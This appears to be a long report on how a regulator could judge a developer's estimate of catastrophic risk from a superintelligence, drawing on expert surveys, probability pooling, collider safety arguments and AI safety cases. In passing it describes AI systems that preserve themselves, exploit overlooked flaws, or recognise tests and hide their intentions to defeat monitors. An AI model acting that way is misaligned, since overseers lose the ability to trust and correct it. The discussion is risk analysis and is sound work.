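The second group also saw examples of rare events, so the experiment doesn't show how much the format matters on its own. Testing that would require giving people the same examples expressed as percentages. Commenting on the results, an FRI employee suggested that experts would be less affected because most already had views on the subject, and that superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates by a factor of a thousand. How much their estimates would change is an open question, and the regulator's decision could depend on it.

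*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people usually treat a very small chance as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is when someone asks them to think about it. Asking the question can therefore change the belief it is meant to measure.

Experts are also sensitive to wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. A consistent person's answers to both questions would lie on the same probability curve, but the two wordings produced different forecasts for every event in the survey. The paper averaged the forecasts into a single curve, which does not show which wording came closer to what the researchers believed.

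Organisers sometimes report experts' answers as if they had asked a different question. The first report from FRI's expert panel stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning a majority, while the second gives it a 23% chance.

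Readers also pointed out that the closest of three descriptions might still be a poor match. FRI corrected the text, which now reports the result as a predicted share of the panel. Combining the 2026 estimates for slow and rapid progress into one overall risk would therefore require the probability of each scenario, which the vote shares do not provide.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose two equally credible experts give the regulator estimates of 20% and 0.12%, and it cannot reconcile them. The average is about 10%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds are 0.25 for 20% and about 0.0012 for 0.12%. The square root of their product is about 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

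The ordinary average of two experts' probabilities is right if one of them has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one who does. A critic of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that relies on geometric pooling, gives the example of a bet whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Somebody who took many such bets would win 25% of them. The geometric mean of the odds gives only about 9%, so a person who used it would turn down a bet that pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise, even though it earns $5 on average.

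One advantage of geometric pooling is that the regulator gets the same result whether they pool the experts' estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose both experts learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each expert's odds rise tenfold, and so do the pooled odds. With ordinary averaging, the order changes the result. Averaging the experts' new estimates of about 71% and 1.2% gives 36%, but updating their old average of 10% gives 53%.

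A defender of ordinary averaging can explain the mismatch. The expert who said 20% had considered the evidence more likely than the other expert did, and so deserves more weight once the evidence appears. If the regulator adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, from half each to about 73% and 27%, the weighted average of the new estimates is also 53%. Ordinary averaging is therefore consistent as long as the regulator reweights the experts by how well they predicted the evidence.

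The methods can also be manipulated in different ways. With ordinary averaging, the pooled estimate of ten experts can be one in a million only if none of them gives more than 1 in 100,000, so one worried expert can block the application. Geometric pooling can let one very confident expert get it approved. For example, if one expert says 20% and another says one in a trillion, the pooled estimate is about 1 in 2 million.

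*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much can depend on the choice. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain. A computer then drew one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The same survey yields four different figures for the chance that an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe, assuming that somebody invents human-level AI:

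| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the participants' direct estimates | 23.2% |
| Average the answers for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the ordinary average of the simulations | 9.65% |
| Take the geometric mean of the simulations' odds | 1.6% |

The essay was an entry in a contest whose sponsor had said that an estimate below 3% would greatly change its plans. The estimates in the last two rows come from the same simulations but fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

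The essay argues that people overestimate the risk because they overlook how much a single low probability lowers a product. In more than half of the simulations, the risk was below 3%. But when the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Uncertainty about the steps therefore produces many simulations with low risk and a few with very high risk, without lowering the average. By that rule, the ordinary average should be about 18.7%, so something else in the model must account for the drop to 9.65%.

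*'Dissolving' AI Risk* also concedes that the method fails if the steps are correlated. Somebody who expects AI to be hard to align with human goals may also expect it to be hard to contain. Drawing each step's estimate from a different person mixes pessimists' and optimists' answers, which removes any such correlation. One critic would instead have pooled people's overall estimates, which keeps each person's reasoning intact.

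In the discussion of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the author agreed that ordinary averaging was better for the coin-like examples but thought that neither average could replace the full distribution. The critics' most useful proposal was to use both averages in turn. Experts with similar knowledge can be thought of as giving noisy readings of the same evidence, so the analyst first takes the geometric average of their estimates for each step, then works out the remaining uncertainty and takes the ordinary average over it to decide how to act.

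Ordinary averaging seems the better choice for the 20% and 0.12% estimates. The two groups had seen much of the same evidence and still held different views of how the world works, and the regulator does not know which view is right. If both deserve equal weight, the estimate is about 10%. Even if the regulator were 99% sure the sceptics were right, the weighted average would be about 0.3%, more than 3,000 times the developer's figure.

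### Why experts disagree

Giving both sides equal weight would be a mistake if one side knew less. Severin Field tested this by surveying AI experts about their familiarity with safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) sorts their beliefs into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off and that will have no goals of its own. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

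Of the 111 respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

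Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophic AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. About 10% of the people who received the survey answered it, and most of the safety researchers who answered came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the work. Respondents' views did not clearly change after they read a short article about AI risk.

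The adversarial collaboration also suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments is not the main cause of disagreement. Its sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and could explain them, but still put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12%. Lack of knowledge may explain why some AI researchers give the subject little thought, but not why well-informed people still disagree.

Selection may also explain the link between knowledge and concern, because people who already find AI frightening are more likely to spend years studying its dangers. In the survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, self-described experts put the risk at 39% on average, compared with 23% for all respondents, and the essay attributes the difference to selection.

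An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers initially put the risk at 30%, and the other 900 put it at 1%. Their average estimate is 3.9%. If half of the worried researchers and 1% of the others go into safety research, the new specialists' average is about 26%, before they have done any safety research. A regulator who consulted only these specialists would mistake the beliefs that led them into the field for the results of their research.

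Selection can also lower an estimate. People who think superintelligence is very dangerous may refuse to work for companies that are trying to build it, so a panel of those companies' employees could be too optimistic. Superforecasters earned their title on questions about the next year or two, where assuming that things will stay much the same is often right. That habit could mislead them about a technology with no precedent. None of this shows that the specialists are wrong, since people may also become worried because they have studied the evidence.

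The tournament may have added another selection effect. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months on such an unusual project may be especially open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The commenter proposed adding a third group of academics from unrelated fields, whose time is about as valuable but who have no history with the subject. Comparing their estimates with the experts' could show how much selection matters, although academics who volunteer to spend many hours debating human extinction might be unusual too.

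## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose the developer combines its tests, extrapolations, fault trees and expert judgements to estimate the probability of catastrophe at one in a million. The regulator can rely on that figure only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't.

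They write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". A report can give only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. A decision-maker needs P(X), which by the rules of probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report leaves out the second term. P(not A) is the probability that the argument has a flaw serious enough to void the figure, and P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if it does.

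Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly help, because the total would still be about one in a million.

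One objection is that a flaw in the argument could have made the estimate too high instead of too low. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary estimates. But there is almost no room below one in a billion and a great deal above it, so nearly any value of P(X|not A) will raise the total. The same two doubts would barely change a moderate estimate, leaving 10% at about 10%.

### How often arguments fail

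Ord and colleagues roughly estimated P(not A) from error rates in other work. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. By one statistical estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

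Ord and colleagues also used studies of hospitals, where staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though a mistake can kill. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but the researchers doubt that analysts' error rates are many orders of magnitude lower. They suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation.

About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports this as errors in one in ten articles, which is a different claim because an article can contain many results.

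None of these rates measures P(not A) directly, because most rounding errors would not invalidate a safety argument, and a report on a possible global catastrophe should get more checking than an ordinary paper. Still, the rates make it hard to believe that a long technical argument has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a serious flaw.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation, and ask how each could fail. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions and masses of the relevant bodies, and calculates their paths. The theory and model don't have to be exactly true, only adequate for the question. Newton's theory is good enough for most asteroids, though not for electrons in an atom. If calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds,

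P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Calculation errors can be simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Errors can also stay hidden if they appear only in extreme cases. Programmers took nine years to find a bug in a standard Java search routine because it affected only very long lists.

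The Castle Bravo test went wrong because its designers' model left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old went wrong because the theory of his time was incomplete. He based it on the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more.

Suppose the regulator is 99% confident in the developer's theory, 97% confident in the model if the theory is adequate, and 99% confident in the calculation. The product is about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance that the argument fails.

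For a superintelligence, 99% confidence in the theory looks too high. The developer would need a theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals and of how a system behaves when it is more intelligent than its overseers. Nobody has tested such a theory on a superintelligence. Calculation errors are probably the smallest worry, because outsiders can easily repeat the calculation. The model is more vulnerable to error because the developer wants a low probability of catastrophe, and people tend to reach the answer they want, which Ord and colleagues call expectation bias.

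### The strangelet calculation

The main test case in *Probing the Improbable* is particle physics. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter, and eventually consume the Earth.

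The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, any strangelet it produces moves at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up before it could do any harm. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be slow enough to survive.

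Dar and colleagues therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. The number of supernovae astronomers see limits how often this can happen. Dar and colleagues calculated a risk below 1 in 10^19 per collision. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the yearly risk was below 2 in a billion.

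Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error, more than a million times the calculated risk. That comparison is a little harsh, because Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values throughout, and many errors would only have reduced the safety margin. A missing consideration is more dangerous than a wrong value, and the older argument had left one out.

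Dar and colleagues also misread what their limit meant when they concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that this does not follow. If the true risk were 2 in a billion a year, the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed over that period.

Brookhaven's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gave theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets and cited the Moon's survival as further evidence. According to Kent, the reviewers first wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after he objected, and said they found the theoretical arguments sufficient by themselves. Kent adds that if the risk had been exactly at the reviewers' limits, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of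 surviving.

A limit is only an upper bound on the risk, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent advises asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were exactly at the limit. At Dar and colleagues' main limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years, going ahead would mean accepting 120 expected deaths.

### The flaw found after five years

Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified another flaw, called observer selection. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety because only survivors can observe it.

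Evidence from other planets and stars avoids most of this problem, because astronomers could notice if any had been destroyed. This evidence does not help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of space to a lower-energy state, which a collision might set off. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred that natural catastrophes of this kind sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review had estimated that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

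Kent disputed the correction in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. Most of the disasters in question can strike a planet only after it forms. A planet that formed late therefore has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that formed early, so its formation date is not evidence about the risk. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for finding loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which could sterilise a region before its planets formed.

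Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, the factor was only 10, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was much smaller than one in a trillion. This objection again concerns the second term of the formula. Kent's 2003 paper needed a correction too, because he had doubled one of the figures he was criticising.

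None of these errors made RHIC dangerous, but they show that an argument with a true conclusion can still contain a flaw that competent people overlook for years.

### Three layers of argument about black holes

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was that it might create a microscopic black hole. Johnson describes how the case for the collider's safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. In a 2003 report, CERN argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed. After a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned more work.

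The result was a study by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Ord and colleagues praise it because each layer of the argument covers for a failure of the one before:

1. Several lines of theory imply that a microscopic black hole would decay almost instantly.
2. If it didn't decay, it should keep the electric charge that it would often have at first. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and these would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are both still here.
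3. If it neither decayed nor stayed charged, it would grow either too slowly to matter or so fast that similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

The third layer depends on the distance below which extra dimensions of space would make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole could not grow significantly inside the Earth during the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that have lasted a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one.

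The evidence comes from fewer stars than this suggests. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that magnetic fields slow the cosmic rays that reach neutron stars and many white dwarfs (both remnants of dead stars), so those stars could not settle the question. Giddings and Mangano identified eight suitable white dwarfs.

The first two layers support each other. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, but Giddings and Mangano note that both processes rest on similar quantum principles. The black hole evaporates if those principles hold; otherwise it should stay charged, and the second layer applies.

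Giddings and Mangano published no probability, concluding only that there was no significant risk. Ord and colleagues asked what P(not A) and P(X|not A) would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time and a limit of *l* expected deaths,

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ *l* / 6.5 billion.

A limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which they chose only as an illustration, makes the right-hand side about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, which they considered optimistic, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim a value that low without a further argument. With a limit of one expected death and the same chance of failure, P(X|not A) would have to be below about 1 in 650,000.

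A defender of the LHC could argue that P(X|not A) is tiny because, even if the safety argument failed, several other exotic things would have to be true before anyone was harmed. That may be right, but it is another argument that also needs checking.

### What the collider's record adds

The LHC started in 2008, and the worst known damage has been to the machine. In a 2007 test, one of its magnet units burst because the designers had overlooked "some very simple balance of forces", in the words of the director of the laboratory that built the unit. Johnson reports that four engineering reviews had missed the error.

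The absence of a catastrophe is evidence against a high risk of a quick one, but it does not show that the safety argument was sound or that Ord and colleagues were wrong to ask for more analysis. A risk of 1.5 in 10 million would almost always pass without a catastrophe. Even if all 18 years since 2008 counted as clean trials, by the rule of three they would only support a yearly risk below about 17%, and observer selection weakens even that bound.

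The record provides even less evidence about a slow catastrophe. Johnson notes that a black hole might take about 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there were one extra dimension and the evidence from white dwarfs were mistaken.

The natural record of such collisions is much longer than the LHC's. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) estimates that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. If we take these figures at face value, the rule of three gives upper limits on the chance of catastrophe of 3 in 100,000 and 3 in a billion per programme. The LHC's own operation barely changes these limits. It mainly adds some direct evidence about slow-moving products, where the comparison with cosmic rays is weakest.

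### Applying the formula to a superintelligence

Now suppose the regulator gives the developer's one-in-a-million report a 5% chance of argument failure, and thinks that catastrophe would have a 10% chance if the argument failed. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5%.

This total is about 5,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. The table shows the total for other values.

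| Chance of argument failure | Total if catastrophe then has a 10% chance | Total at 1% | Total at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |

Only the last entry comes close to the developer's figure, at about two in a million.

P(X|not A) is itself a guess, as the developer could fairly object, but a regulator who leaves out the second term is in effect guessing that it equals zero. The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, from the eight-week discussion, can serve as a rough check. If the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, these figures give totals of about 0.006% and 1%. Even the lower total is some 60 times the risk the developer reports.

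Those estimates cover AI in general up to 2100, so they are imperfect substitutes. The right value could be lower, because safeguards may work even if the argument for them is flawed. It could also be higher, because a superintelligence might find and use a flaw that the developer overlooked.

An argument can lower a regulator's risk estimate only as far as the regulator trusts the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that 99% confidence in an argument can reduce a previous estimate by at most a factor of 100. With that confidence, a regulator who put the risk at 10% before reading the report, and would return to 10% on finding a flaw, could go no lower than 0.1%. To get down to one in a million, the regulator would need to believe there is less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the argument is wrong.

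Some critics think this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. This reply does little to help the developer, because researchers have described specific ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and the regulator has no reason to assume that refusing permission is equally dangerous. If the developer argues that a superintelligence would prevent other catastrophes, the regulator should apply the same formula to that argument.

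*Probing the Improbable* could also be wrong, and Ord and colleagues apply their method to that possibility. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a reader should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the corrected figure of one in a million is right. The average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure. The same doubt would reduce the estimate for the superintelligence from 0.5% to 0.05%, which is still 500 times what the developer reported.

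### Estimates close to certainty

The correction lowers very high estimates for the same reason that it raises very low ones. Suppose opponents of the application argue that catastrophe is 99.9% certain. If their argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 20%, the total is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 92%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.1% to about 8%. A 92% chance of catastrophe is still a very good reason to refuse permission, but the opponents can no longer treat catastrophe as almost certain.

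*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The chance of a programming error or a confused analyst is far greater than one in a billion, so a reader who knows nothing else about the election should move their estimate back towards even odds.

The corrected figure always lies between P(X|A) and P(X|not A). If the two are equal, doubt about the argument does not change the figure. For example, the one-in-a-billion chance that a particular person will win a lottery with a billion players needs no correction, because even if the lottery is rigged, there is no more reason to think it is rigged for that person than for anyone else. The developer could claim the same exception only by showing that catastrophe would be just as unlikely if its reasoning were wrong.

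### Independent arguments and shared flaws

Since every argument has some chance of failure, the second term never reaches zero. But a second argument can shrink it, as in the layered case for the LHC. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of failure and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when every argument fails, adding the second argument reduces the added risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 4,000.

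The gain depends heavily on the arguments failing independently. The last column of the table shows the result if each argument still has a 5% chance of failure, but one percentage point of that comes from a flaw that all the arguments share.

| Number of arguments | Added risk if they fail independently | Added risk with a 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 860 |
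| 3 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 4 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Four independent arguments would bring the added risk below one in a million, but with the shared flaw it cannot fall below 1 in 1,000, however many arguments the developer adds. The stolen password that defeats several safeguards has the same effect.

Arguments that look independent may share an assumption. Kent notes that the evidence from the Moon and stars seemed to support the theoretical case against strangelets, but physicists had to use theory to interpret it. If the theory were wrong, both arguments might fail. Similarly, a developer might offer a long record of safe behaviour, a study of the model's written reasoning and a successful trial of its monitor. A system that could recognise tests and hide its intentions might undermine all three.

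Reviewers can share a motive as well as an assumption. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety were from CERN's theory division. Johnson reports that one of CERN's leading theorists later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". Frontier AI experts who depend on the developer for work or access would have a similar problem.

Ord and colleagues recommend having outsiders reproduce the calculations and setting up two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and the other to argue that it is real. They think these methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. If so, the regulator could get much closer to a low figure, but the teams would need different assumptions as well as different members.

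### A safety case in seven parts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure confidence in an actual AI safety argument. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. Reviewers first look for doubts that could defeat the argument and try to resolve them. They then assign a probability to each basic part and combine these into an overall level of confidence.

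Barrett and colleagues applied it to a small piece of a case about cyberattacks. The piece concludes that if criminals use the AI for a new kind of attack, the developer can detect this and take the system offline within seven days. It rests on three claims:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within another five days.
- The system goes offline within one day after that.

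Each of the three claims needs evidence and a justification for relying on it. A further justification connects the claims to the conclusion, which makes seven parts.

One way to combine the seven probabilities is to multiply them, which assumes the parts are independent. The other, called the sum of doubts, adds up the chances that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 1. With illustrative values, including 60% for the evidence on monitoring, multiplication gave an overall confidence of about 20%. The sum of doubts gave a result below zero, which the method rounds up to zero.

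Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the conclusion. They need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, whichever method they use. They expect this level to be extremely difficult to reach, and the full safety case has many more parts.

The paper makes a small mistake in stating that the sum of doubts is exact if the doubts are independent. The sum is exact only if no two doubts can be true at once. Otherwise, it gives a lower limit on confidence. The mistake does not affect the 99.3%.

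A more serious weakness of the scoring is that a more thorough safety case can get a lower score. Each extra claim adds some doubt, even if the developer included it to make the reasoning clearer. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the score by hand, but Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. The methods also ignore connections between claims, which may depend on the same staff and budget. They give no credit for a second, different argument for the same claim. Barrett and colleagues therefore leave open whether a better-structured case could reach the confidence needed when the possible harms are catastrophic.

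Researchers had language models play the experts in a Delphi procedure to make the probabilities easier to reproduce. This helps outsiders check how the developer reached a number. But if the experts are all copies of the same model, they may agree only because they share a mistake.

A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. Suppose it drops its argument that the risk is one in a million, which has a 5% chance of failing, and argues only that the risk is 1 in 1,000. If the simpler argument has a 1% chance of failing, and catastrophe again has a 10% chance when it fails, the total risk is about 0.2%, compared with 0.5% for the original argument. The regulator should find the more modest report more reassuring, although 0.2% is still 2,000 times the risk the developer first claimed.

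## How earlier estimates for untried systems turned out

The 5% chance of argument failure in these calculations was a guess. A regulator might hope to replace it with a measured rate by collecting cases in which experts judged the danger of something untried and comparing their judgements with what happened. Ord and colleagues think the historical record is often the best source for such rates, though it may give only rough bounds.

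### Trinity, 1945

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert. Three years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had asked whether such an explosion could set fire to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air react too, the fire would spread around the world.

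Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, checked the idea at once. He told Horgan in a 1991 interview, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found it "just incredibly unlikely".

The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, so nobody can have relied on it at Trinity, although the earlier reasoning was probably similar. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

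In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast nitrogen fusion would release energy in a mass of very hot air with how fast electrons would radiate it away. The report gives no probability. A fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such energies, so they assumed that every collision between nuclei would cause a reaction. They also assumed that all the energy released would stay in the air nearby. Even under these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

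The safety factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, fell to only about 1.6 at the most extreme temperatures they considered. But according to the abstract, reprinted in part in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching those temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In that much hot air, light would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy.

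The three physicists ended less confidently than they began. They saw a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and called for more research because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The fact that the air did not ignite is weak evidence for the calculation, just as the LHC's safe operation is weak evidence for its safety argument. Later checks are better evidence. In a 1946 article, Bethe argued that the material around an atomic bomb would be much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions there would be less frequent than in stars. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that a spreading reaction in the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to start it.

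### Where "three in a million" comes from

The figure of about three in a million that people attach to Trinity comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck had interviewed Arthur Compton, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had told about Teller's worry. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been higher than that. It was slightly lower, so the project went on.

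Three in a million was therefore a limit, or what a regulator would call a tolerable level of risk. Buck reported only that the estimate fell just below it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at the limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

Later writers changed the number. Horgan writes that Compton calculated the odds as "slightly less" than one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's limit and is presented as an estimate instead of a limit. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a news report that repeats this version. The 3 in 100,000 sometimes given in connection with the Compton constant is ten times Buck's limit, so the highest and lowest versions differ by a factor of 90.

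Buck's version may not be reliable either. Bethe said she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all of ignition. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. In the memoir, Compton wanted a firm conclusion that a bomb could not make the air or the sea explode, and he set no numerical limit.

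The figure of three in a million comes from a magazine article. No known calculation gives that or any other probability, so a developer who cited it as the standard that the Manhattan Project met would have only the article as a source.

Bethe objected to assigning a probability to atmospheric ignition because he thought it was "simply impossible". Ord and colleagues would answer that a proof of impossibility gives a probability of zero only if the proof is sound. Bethe turned out to be right, and he had good reason to be confident because he had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun. No developer has comparable knowledge of how a superintelligence works.

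### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, most likely 6. It released 15 megatons, about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, according to a caption in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb. Newspapers reported similar figures within weeks. One report, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, gave a forecast of 4 to 6 megatons and a result of about 14.

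The fuel contained two forms of lithium. When the designers calculated the yield, they counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, which made more tritium and so more fusion.

Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and one died that September.

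The result was almost twice the top of the designers' range, which allowed for uncertainty about known reactions but not for a reaction they had missed.

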